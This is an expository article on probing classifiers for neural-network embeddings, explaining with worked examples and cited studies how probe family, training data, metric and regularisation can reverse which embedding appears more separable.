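# How the choice of probe classifier changes which embedding looks more separable

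## What a probe score measures

Probing examines a trained neural network by training a second, much simpler model on the network's internal output. For each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, the network computes a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, called the input's *embedding* (many papers call it a representation). Each embedding is a point in a space with one axis per number, and inputs with similar content tend to be near each other.

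Researchers use probing to find out what a network has learned, and also to compare networks. To compare two networks, a researcher collects labelled examples, runs them all through both networks and stores the embeddings. Both networks stay *frozen*, meaning that their weights don't change. The researcher then trains a classifier, called the *probe*, on part of the first network's embeddings, measures how often it predicts the right label on the rest, and repeats the procedure for the second network. The researcher scores the probe on held-out examples because a flexible enough classifier can memorise its training examples, and its score on those would then show only memorisation. People usually call the embedding with the higher held-out score more separable.

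The word "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who fitted a classifier to each layer of a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared these classifiers to thermometers because they take a reading without disturbing the model, which stays frozen. But unlike sound thermometers, which rank two rooms the same way by warmth, two sound probes can rank the same two embeddings differently by separability. A *ranking reversal* occurs when one probe scores embedding A above embedding B and another scores B above A on the same examples.

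Changing the amount of labelled data used to train a probe can reverse which of two embeddings scores higher. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) compared image networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures, using the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. It used *linear probes*, which separate classes with flat boundaries, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the embedding's numbers into class probabilities. When the probe trained on all the labelled images, a network called SwAV reached 76% accuracy and one called MSN reached 74%. When the same kind of probe trained on three labelled images per category, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN to 63%.

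### Why information cannot rank embeddings

An embedding with a higher linear probe score doesn't necessarily hold more information about the label. Mutual information measures that information as the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that knowing the embedding removes. An invertible transformation of the embedding can change a linear probe's score, but it leaves the mutual information unchanged.

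Two embeddings can carry the same information about a label and still get different scores from a linear probe. For example, an embedding might have two coordinates and four tight clusters of equal size, with red clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and blue clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In this exclusive-or pattern, a point is red when its coordinates have the same sign, and no straight line separates red from blue. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate wherever the second is negative moves the red clusters to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the blue ones to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a vertical line separates them perfectly. Repeating the flip restores the original arrangement, which a linear probe cannot separate. Because the flip is reversible, both embeddings determine the label completely.

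For language models the point has more force than a toy example suggests. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that the embeddings from the language model BERT carry exactly as much information about a grammatical label as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences share an embedding. They called the condition mild. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. With probability one over the random starting weights, and after any finite number of training steps, different prompts give different embeddings at the last token. Billions of tests on six models turned up no collision. Two such models tie exactly on information about any label, because each embedding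 keeps everything in the text. (The proof does not cover embeddings that someone has since rounded or averaged, and those can lose information.)

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from the tie. Pimentel and colleagues took mutual information as the natural meaning of probing. On that reading, one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the embedding. They ended by urging the field to define "ease of extraction" instead. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) answered in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information was never the goal. They pointed out that a table assigning every sentence its own arbitrary integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's embeddings do, but is far less useful. Only this second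 view is workable for ranking two embeddings, since the first so often rates them equal.

Information about the input cannot increase from layer to layer (the data processing inequality). Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell almost steadily, from 99% on raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier that is invertible up to its final step, and linear probes still did better with depth. This is nearly a clean demonstration, but the researchers averaged each layer's output over image positions before fitting the probes, which discards information.

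### Separability depends on a family of rules

If information is the wrong quantity, the right one must depend on the probe. A *probe family* is the set of prediction rules that a probe can learn, such as all linear rules or all decision trees of depth three. *Separability* is how well a specified probe family can distinguish the classes using the embedding, with specified data and fitting. The claim "embedding A is more separable" is therefore incomplete without a probe family.

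Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the mathematics for the family's part in this. Write $Z$ for the embedding, $Y$ for the label and $\mathcal{V}$ for the family. Each rule $f$ in the family assigns a probability to every possible label, and pays a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs one bit and one tenth costs 3.3 bits. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the average penalty of the family's best rule:

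$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left(-\log_2 f(Y \mid Z)\right)$$

*Usable information* is the label uncertainty without the embedding minus the uncertainty with it, each under the family's best rule:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the rule receives no embedding and so makes the same prediction for every example. With two equally common classes, the best such prediction gives each class a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of one bit. If the best rule in the family uses the embedding to give the true label a probability of 0.9 on every example, the loss drops to 0.15 bits and the usable information is 0.85 bits. Xu and colleagues require the family to include rules that ignore the embedding, so that usable information is never negative. Logistic regression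 meets this condition because its weights can be set to zero.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because unlimited computation could break the code. But for a family of ordinary text classifiers, the plain text has much more usable information than the encrypted version, which has almost none. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and embeddings connected by an invertible map tie again.

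The first term of the formula is the same for both embeddings, so it cancels when they are compared. Ranking them by usable information therefore means ranking them by the lowest average penalty the probe family can reach on each. The researcher estimates this minimum from the trained probe's penalty on held-out examples. The estimate is too high on average, because no trained probe can beat the best one in its family. Accuracy can rank the embeddings differently because it ignores how confident each prediction was.

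Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of a probe family as a hypothesis about how the embedding encodes the label. A low linear score refutes only the hypothesis that the encoding is linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of sentence structure, which a nonlinear probe recovered more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. When an embedding is rotated, shifted or stretched without collapsing any dimension, each linear rule has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that a probe family should have this property for its results to count as facts about the embedding. A family without it can make a label look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another.

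Separability as a matter of degree is also different from the textbook yes-or-no sense, in which a dataset is "linearly separable" if flat boundaries classify all of it without error. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, tested five language-model embeddings on part-of-speech labels in this strict sense. A linear classifier fitted the training data perfectly for four of them and reached 99.97% for the fifth, RoBERTa-large, which they classed as non-linear. That is correct under the strict definition, but a gap of 0.03 percentage points on training data would hardly change a held-out score.

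### The four parts of a probe's error

Usable information assumes the best rule in the family. Real probes fall short of it, since they learn from a limited number of examples through an imperfect fitting procedure. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a trained model's avoidable error into three pieces, and with the unavoidable error the total has four:

$$\text{error} = \text{unavoidable} + \text{family} + \text{data} + \text{fitting}$$

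The *unavoidable* part is the error that the best possible classifier of any kind would make on this embedding. The *family* part (approximation error) is the extra error of the best rule in the probe family. The *data* part (estimation error) is the error added by choosing the rule in that family that does best on a finite training set instead of the one that is best on all possible examples. The *fitting* part (optimisation error) is the difference in error between the rule that does best on the training set and the one the software returned, perhaps because it stopped early.

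Rosenberg's lecture slides *Excess Risk Decomposition* (2018) work through an example with known error rates. Points are spread evenly over a square, with 90% orange on one side of the diagonal and 10% orange on the other. Even someone who knows these proportions misclassifies 10% of the points, so the unavoidable part of the error is 0.10. Decision trees can cut only parallel to the sides of the square, so they approximate the diagonal with a staircase. The best tree of depth three misclassifies 15% of the points, which makes the family part 0.05. A depth-three tree trained on 1,024 points misclassified 17.6%, which leaves about 0.026 for data and fitting together.

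Deeper trees reduce the part of the error that comes from the probe family but increase the part that comes from limited training data. The best possible depth-eight tree errs 10.2% of the time, but the one trained on 1,024 points erred 16.2% of the time, compared with 14.4% for a trained depth-four tree. With 8,192 points, the depth-eight tree's error fell to 12.1%, which is lower than any depth-four tree can achieve. A linear probe could follow the diagonal exactly, so none of its error would come from the probe family.

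The fitting part can be negative because, as Rosenberg notes, a probe that stops short of the best fit to its training data sometimes does better on new data. For logistic regression, it can be made very small because the loss has no false minima where the software could get stuck. Other classifiers are less dependable. In one of Zhou and Srikumar's tasks, labelling the meanings of prepositions, a single classifier's accuracy varied by up to about 8% between training runs, several times the gap between SwAV and MSN on the full data.

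Only the unavoidable part depends on the embedding and the label alone, not on the probe, and nobody can observe it directly. If two embeddings both keep all their inputs distinct, as the language models in the theorem above do, the unavoidable part is the same for both. The whole difference between their scores then comes from the parts that depend partly on the probe.

This also explains the results for SwAV and MSN. Dubois and colleagues divide the error slightly differently, because they also count errors from the network's own training, but their split includes parts similar to the family and data parts. Linear rules work better on SwAV's embedding than on MSN's, so SwAV scores higher when labels are plentiful. But a linear probe needs more examples to find those rules in SwAV's embedding, so MSN scores higher when there are only three labels per category. Usable information wouldn't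 capture this difference, because it doesn't depend on how many examples the probe needs. Across the 169 networks Dubois and colleagues examined, limited probe data has become the largest source of error in recent models, even though the standard test trains the probe on ImageNet's full training set.

### A reversal in two dimensions

The family part can reverse a ranking by itself, even with unlimited data and perfect fitting. Suppose embedding A consists of the four clusters from before, in their original exclusive-or arrangement, and embedding B has two equally common classes that overlap. In B, the first coordinate of each class follows a normal distribution with variance one, centred at −1 for red and +1 for blue, and the second coordinate is noise.

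On A, the best line separates one corner cluster from the other three and classifies three of the four clusters correctly, for 75% accuracy. Logistic regression does not find that line because it minimises the logarithmic penalty, not the number of mistakes. Red and blue have the same average position, so the loss has zero slope when the weights are zero. The loss is bowl-shaped, so this flat point is its minimum. The fitted probe therefore gives every point a probability of one half, which is no better than chance. In a real sample, the clusters differ slightly in size, so the weights are tiny instead of zero. A cluster then falls on the correct side if it contains more than a quarter of the training points. One run may score 25% and another 75%, with an average of 50%.

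A tree of depth two can classify nearly every point correctly by splitting on the sign of the first coordinate and then on the sign of the second. But the usual algorithm picks splits one at a time, and no first split at zero helps on its own, so in practice a tree can have a large fitting error on this pattern.

On B, the best possible classifier cuts at zero on the first coordinate. It misclassifies points that fall more than one standard deviation from their class mean towards the other class. This happens 15.9% of the time, so no classifier can exceed 84.1% accuracy. A linear probe and a decision tree can both make this cut.

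| Probe | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Usable information, A | Usable information, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible line | 75% | 84.1% | – | – |
| Logistic regression | 50% | 84.1% | 0 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Depth-two tree, well-chosen splits | nearly 100% | 84.1% | nearly 1 bit | about 0.45 bits |
| Any classifier at all | nearly 100% | 84.1% | nearly 1 bit | 0.49 bits |

B scores higher with linear probes, and A scores higher with trees. The bottom row gives the total information in each embedding. A holds about twice as much as B, so linear probes give the higher score to the embedding with less information. The first two rows show that the result also depends heavily on the metric, since the best line classifies 75% of A correctly while A's usable information for logistic regression is zero.

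After the sign flip described earlier, A contains the same information as before, and a line classifies it almost perfectly. A then ranks first with both the linear probe and the tree.

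## Deciding what the comparison should show

In the two-dimensional example, B looks more separable with a linear probe, while A looks more separable with a tree. Both results are correct because the probes measure different kinds of separability. A researcher therefore has to decide which kind to compare before choosing a probe.

Sometimes the people comparing embeddings already know which classifier they will use. Suppose a hospital plans to train a random forest on the embeddings of 2,000 labelled scans. The right probe is then a random forest with the same settings, trained on about 2,000 scans. The ranking of SwAV and MSN reversed when the number of labels changed, so a probe trained on far more data could lead the hospital to choose the wrong network.

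A researcher who wants to know which embedding makes a property easier to read out needs to restrict the probes to one family, usually linear probes, and estimate the usable information for that family. To find out which embedding contains more information about the property, the researcher needs to remove that restriction. The best-performing probe of any kind then gives the closest estimate, though theory already predicts a tie for many pairs of language models.

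Finally, a researcher may want to know what information the model uses, which a probe score alone can't show. A high score shows that a trained classifier can recover the label from the embedding, but the model's later layers may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to perform an *intervention*, which means changing the embedding and checking whether the model's output changes to match.

### Simple probes or powerful ones

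Some researchers want a probe to measure all the information an embedding contains, while others want it to measure how easily that information can be read out. They have mostly debated this as a question of how powerful the probe should be.

Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear partly because the networks they studied end in a linear layer. Training therefore pushes the last embedding towards linear separability, and a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how linearly separable the classes already are there. They also worried about overfitting, since a large enough model can fit even random labels on ImageNet.

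Later work added a stronger argument for simplicity: a flexible probe might solve the task itself, and its high score would then be a fact about the probe. John Hewitt and Percy Liang pressed this point in 2019. Pimentel and colleagues replied that it rests on a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn the task from information that the embedding supplies. Any probe $q$ that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

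$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the embedding, and $H_q(Y \mid Z)$ is the probe's average log loss. They recommend the best-performing probe because, apart from sampling noise, no probe can overestimate the mutual information between the label and the embedding.

Pimentel and colleagues searched for the best probe and still got rankings that the theory rules out. For each language and embedding, they trained 50 neural networks of different sizes and kept the best. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. BERT's embedding determines the word, so it must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as fastText's vector does. Yet their estimates put BERT ahead in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they put fastText ahead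 by 4% of the label's total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data.

The two camps also drew opposite conclusions from the same result. A linear probe labelled parts of speech more accurately from the second layer of the language model ELMo than from its context-free bottom layer, but a small neural network probe did not. Hewitt and Liang counted this against the neural network probe. Pimentel and colleagues thought it called for a still stronger probe, since the linear result showed only that the information is more accessible in the second layer. But the linear result is enough if the comparison is meant to show accessibility.

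Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a rich embedding and a probe that learns the task. They also showed that the two sides' methods for choosing a probe are nearly equivalent. Hewitt and Liang compare the real task with one that has random labels, and Pimentel and colleagues compare the embedding with an impoverished version of itself. The errors of the two methods differ only by irrelevant terms, and the methods mostly selected the same probes in experiments.

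*Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and simplicity as two goals to trade off. Embeddings can be compared this way by plotting accuracy against probe complexity for each one. The ranking depends on complexity only if the curves cross. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the field, mentions a few studies in which complex probes scored higher but the relative trends stayed similar, though it calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal.

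A probe's complexity is hard to define. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that simple probes may reveal how easily later users could exploit the information. But they pointed out that the number of layers doesn't measure simplicity, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough.

### Probe families derived from invariance

Lee and Kondor tried to derive which families of probe to permit instead of choosing them by taste. They imagined two language models that produce identical outputs on every input. The two models' behaviour shows the same properties, so a probe trained on one should have a counterpart on the other that makes the same predictions.

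The models' embeddings can still differ, but at the last layer they can differ in only one way. A language model multiplies its final embedding $z$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each possible next word. If the second model has embedding $z'$ and matrix $W'$, of the same sizes, then identical scores mean that $W'z' = Wz$ for every input. Provided that both matrices have full rank and the embeddings span the whole space, solving this equation gives

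$$z' = Mz$$

for a single invertible matrix $M$. If the final layer also adds a constant to each word's score, the embeddings can differ by a shift as well. Together these are the *affine* maps: rotations, stretches, shears and shifts. The model's behaviour doesn't depend on which of these coordinate systems it happens to use, which is why Lee and Kondor want a probe family to offer the same predictions in all of them.

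The family of all continuous functions satisfies this condition, so Lee and Kondor also require the probe to be shallow, meaning that its scoring rules form a finite-dimensional linear space. A list of coefficients of fixed, finite length specifies each rule, and the sum of two rules is also in the family. They prove that only polynomials up to some chosen degree meet both conditions. Degree one gives the linear probe, and degree two adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

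The shallowness condition matters more than it might seem. A neural network with a fixed number of hidden units can also make the same predictions after any affine map, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such networks usually needs more hidden units than either has. A decision tree that splits on one coordinate at a time fails the invariance test, since a rotation turns its splits into diagonal ones, which it cannot make.

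The theorem also doesn't determine which degree of probe to use, and that choice can reverse the ranking. In the two-dimensional example, a degree-two probe can multiply A's coordinates together and read the class from the sign of the product, so it scores A above B. The linear probe, which is also on the permitted list, scores B above A.

In Lee and Kondor's synthetic tests, the required degree matched the prediction. On the exclusive-or pattern, placed at random in 64 dimensions, a linear probe scored 50.1% and a quadratic probe scored 100%. On other patterns that needed degree $N$, for $N$ from two to eight, a probe of degree $N-1$ scored at chance.

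They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Agreement depends on a product of two features, because the words agree when both are singular or both are plural. A full quadratic probe on a 768-number embedding has 296,065 coefficients, so they trained 30 linear probes on each word and then fitted the final classifier to the resulting 60 scores. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On the largest of three models, a linear classifier reached 0.755, a full quadratic classifier reached 0.872 because it overfitted, and a classifier limited to one product of two linear scores reached 0.955.

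All three classifiers ranked the Pythia models by size on this task. On a harder one, which combined agreement with the verb's tense, each put a different model first:

| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | **0.635** | 0.684 | 0.798 |
| 160 million | 0.612 | **0.689** | 0.800 |
| 410 million | 0.614 | 0.672 | **0.803** |

The standard deviations over ten resamples range from 0.006 to 0.016, so most of these gaps could be noise. The clearest gap is the smallest model's lead under the linear probe.

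In a further test, Lee and Kondor moved linear probes from one model to another. They discarded the directions that none of their probes used and aligned the rest using unlabelled text. Probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B then detected five properties in Mistral-7B without any labels from Mistral, with AUROC from 0.67 for jailbreak attempts to 0.97 for sentiment. Two embeddings can therefore be much alike in the directions that linear probes use, even if they differ in others.

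The argument for affine maps is exact only at the final layer, but many comparisons use middle layers. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could permit other probe families.

### Measuring geometry without training a classifier

Zhou and Srikumar tried to avoid choosing a classifier family. They reasoned that an embedding suits a task if many classifiers, with straight or curved boundaries, would fit the training data. Nobody can list them all, so their program DirectProbe looks for the gaps that any such boundary would have to pass through. It starts with each training example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label. It rejects a merge if the new cluster's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains its points, would overlap a cluster with a different label.

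If the program ends with one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate every pair of classes. On part-of-speech tagging, which has 17 labels, the program found 17 clusters in four embeddings and 1,487 in RoBERTa-large. Yet the linear classifier mentioned earlier misclassified only about five of the 16,860 training words on RoBERTa-large. A few hard-to-separate examples can evidently multiply the number of clusters, so the count is a poor measure of how close an embedding is to linearly separable.

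The width of the gaps is more informative. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging, the smallest gap between clusters of different labels grew from 0.30 to 0.77, and the best classifier's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 96.0%. But doubling every coordinate of an embedding doubles its gaps, so raw distances can't be used to rank two models whose embeddings differ in scale. DirectProbe also still relies on classifiers, because it computes the gaps by fitting linear support vector machines, which find the flat boundary with the widest margin.

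The clusters can also classify test examples by giving each one the label of its nearest cluster. The accuracy of this method correlated strongly with that of the best of 21 trained classifiers, but the two can rank embeddings differently. On relations between pairs of nouns, ELMo ranked last of five embeddings with the best trained classifier but third with the nearest cluster.

The ranking also reverses between individual classifiers in Zhou and Srikumar's results. On the meanings of prepositions, logistic regression scored RoBERTa-large above BERT-base in all ten runs (77.5–77.9% against 75.9–76.6%). A neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units usually scored BERT-base higher (75.5–78.8% against 73.7–75.7%). The test set has 457 examples, so one percentage point is fewer than five examples.

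### What a high linear score leaves open

Even when a linear probe is the right choice, it can score well on two very different embeddings. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) studied this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, using images whose *factors* are known, such as the positions of the objects in a scene. In what they call a *linear world model*, the factors account for most of the embedding's variation, and the points lie close to a flat sheet. In a *kernel machine*, the network has expanded its input into many nonlinear features. A linear probe can still recover the factors, but most of the variation is unrelated to them.

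A kernel machine can support accurate probes without having learned anything. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover any sufficiently smooth target to any desired accuracy. In a simulation with two factors, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for a probe to recover both almost perfectly.

They propose three diagnostics to tell the two pictures apart. *Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and predicts the embedding from the factors. Its score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. Suppose an embedding contains $k$ factors with variance one and $M$ unrelated coordinates with variance $s^2$. The ordinary, forward probe recovers the factors perfectly, but

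$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{k}{k + s^2 M}$$

With 12 factors and 756 unrelated coordinates of variance one, this is 0.016. The score also has a ceiling, because a linear map from $r$ independent factors can account for no more variation than the embedding's top $r$ principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most. Dividing scores by this ceiling makes them more comparable between networks.

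*Spectral concentration* rescales those top $r$ components to equal variance and measures how much of them is linear in the factors. The third diagnostic, *transfer*, trains a forward probe on images in one visual style and tests it on another. Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores don't prove one. In the simulation, networks 1,024 units wide all had a forward $R^2$ of 1.00. Their reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 after training without it, and about 0.2 with no training.

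The main experiment used six pretrained image networks and 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, with twelve position factors. Each cell gives the pretrained network first and an untrained copy second, and the transfer column gives correlations:

| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
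| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

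Pretraining clearly adds structure, but none of these networks comes close to a linear world model. The forward and reverse scores rank the DINOv3 models in opposite orders. The large model gives better forward predictions, but the factors account for less of its variation. It is still the better choice for someone who plans to train a linear classifier, because variation that the classifier can ignore does little harm.

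The forward scores also depend on how the probe is fitted. With one fixed penalty on large probe weights, the untrained DINOv3 base model scored 0.33 and the pretrained model scored 0.88. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.91. The untrained features vary much less, so the probe needs larger weights to use them, and the fixed penalty restricts it more. With ResNet-50, an older design, the untrained copy even had the higher forward score, 0.95 against 0.93.

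On standard sets of simpler computer-drawn images, the diagnostics sometimes favoured untrained networks. For DINOv3 on dSprites, forward $R^2$ was 0.42 with pretraining and 0.16 without, but reverse $R^2$ was 0.09 with pretraining and 0.61 without. The untrained embedding varies along very few directions, and position and scale account for much of the difference between such plain images. On 3D Shapes, another of these sets, raw pixels alone reached a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84.

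The sign of some of these comparisons depended on how the researchers encoded the factors as numbers. The main encoding scaled ordered factors from 0 to 1, wrote angles as a sine and a cosine, and left out categories such as shape. One alternative gave every factor a scaled index, and another added a separate column for each category. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the pretrained network's reverse $R^2$ was 0.559 below that of its untrained copies with the main encoding, 0.075 above with the index, and 0.094 below with the extra columns. For CLIP on MPI3D, a set of robot arm images, it was 0.057 above with the main encoding, 0.213 below with the index, and 0.418 below with the extra columns. The sign stayed the same for the other four pairs of network and image set. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a reverse comparison is defined only for a fully specified encoding and is not a score of a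 network's quality.

Their diagnostics are linear and based on variance, so they give low scores to a factor that a network encodes faithfully along a curve or in a direction with little variation.

### How Othello-GPT's labels changed the result

The wording of the labels misled researchers in a well-known case. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never given a board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then probed its embeddings for whether each square was black, white or empty.

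Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 22.2% on the seventh of the trained network's eight layers, compared with 28.7% on an untrained network. Small neural-network probes had error rates of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one. The trained network had the lower error rate with both kinds of probe, but the gap was 6.5 points with linear probes and 24.5 with neural-network probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

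In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same trained model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, higher than the 98.7% that neural-network probes had reached with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures and finds that linear probes work even on a one-layer version of the model.

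The original failure follows the exclusive-or pattern. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so its colour depends on the combination of two features, not on either alone. A linear probe can find the empty squares but has trouble telling black from white. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%. The linear probes scored between 75% and 80%. Compared with a model that tracked absolute colours, this model would look less separable to a linear probe trained on black and white labels, but more separable to one trained on "mine" and "yours".

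Neither probe's accuracy could show that the model uses the board state, so both teams edited the embeddings to test this. Li and colleagues adjusted them until their probe classified one disc as flipped, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited model made an average of 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board. Li's method cut this to 0.12 and Nanda's to 0.10, so the model does use the board state that the probes found.

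But the model may not rely on its board representation throughout the game. In the second half, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in a layer before the one where they found the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough once few squares are empty. Interventions still worked on those late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. They suspect the model runs more than one circuit at once.

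## Fitting logistic regression so that it treats both embeddings alike

When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty instead of using one fixed value, the gap between the pretrained and untrained DINOv3 models shrank from 55 points to 25. Logistic regression has a similar penalty and can distort a comparison in the same way.

With two classes, logistic regression gives each coordinate of the embedding $z$ a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and adds a constant $b$, the intercept. The total is the *log-odds* of class 1, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities:

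$$\log \frac{p(y=1 \mid z)}{p(y=0 \mid z)} = w \cdot z + b$$

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and log-odds of 3 mean about 0.95. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the log-odds are 0. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights.

To find the weights, the software minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \frac{1}{2C} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the log loss on training example $i$, in natural logarithms, and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is the *L2 penalty*, which limits overfitting by keeping the weights small. A larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. Many published probes use the Python library scikit-learn, whose *LogisticRegression* applies this penalty by default with $C = 1$, so a researcher who never mentions regularisation has probably used it. Version 1.10 deprecates $C$ in favour of alpha, which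 equals $1/C$. The loss grows with the number of examples but the penalty doesn't, so the same $C$ restrains a probe less when it has more training data.

### What logistic regression assumes

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are linear in the coordinates and that the examples are independent. It does not assume that the coordinates are normally distributed, so it can also be used on binary codes.

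Normal distributions do provide one case in which the linear assumption holds exactly. Suppose the two classes have means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread and tilt of each cloud of points. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities plus the logarithm of the ratio of the class frequencies, $\pi_1/\pi_0$. Both densities contain the same quadratic term in $z$, which cancels and leaves

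$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_0^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_0 - \mu_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_1\right) + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

Embedding B in the two-dimensional example fits this description, with log-odds equal to twice its first coordinate.

If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, so the log-odds include $-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top(\Sigma_1^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1})z$ and the best boundary is generally curved. For example, take two equally common classes on a line, both centred at zero, with standard deviations 1 and 3. The best rule assigns points within 1.57 of zero to the narrow class and is right 74% of the time. Logistic regression gives every point a probability of one half, as it did on the exclusive-or pattern. A quadratic probe would find the best rule.

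A linear probe's score is still valid when the true boundary is curved. The fit still seeks the best linear rule, and the resulting shortfall counts toward the family part of the probe's error. Dependent examples are a more serious problem because they can make a small difference look well established. If thousands of ten-second windows of brain activity come from one patient, the fitting procedure counts each window as independent evidence. Error bars calculated over windows will be too narrow, and a test set that includes the training patients will give scores that are too high. The researcher should keep each patient's windows on one side of the split and calculate error bars over patients.

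### Why the same C penalises embeddings unequally

Suppose someone multiplies every coordinate of an embedding by $s$. Dividing the weights by $s$ leaves every prediction and every loss as it was, but the penalty changes:

$$\frac{1}{2C} \left\lVert \frac{w}{s} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2Cs^2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Fitting the enlarged embedding with $C$ is therefore the same as fitting the original with $Cs^2$. Multiplying an embedding by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $C$ by 100, so two embeddings that differ only in their units can get different scores.

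Such differences in scale are common. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, measured the embeddings of BIOT, a network pretrained on electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of brain activity. The coordinates of untrained copies had standard deviations 3.5 to 11 times larger than those of the pretrained network, so at equal $C$ the penalty on the untrained embedding would be about 12 to 120 times weaker in effect. On one layer of a second network, CBraMod, the standard deviation was 0.057 with pretrained weights and 7.32 with random ones, which would make the penalty about 16,000 times weaker with random weights.

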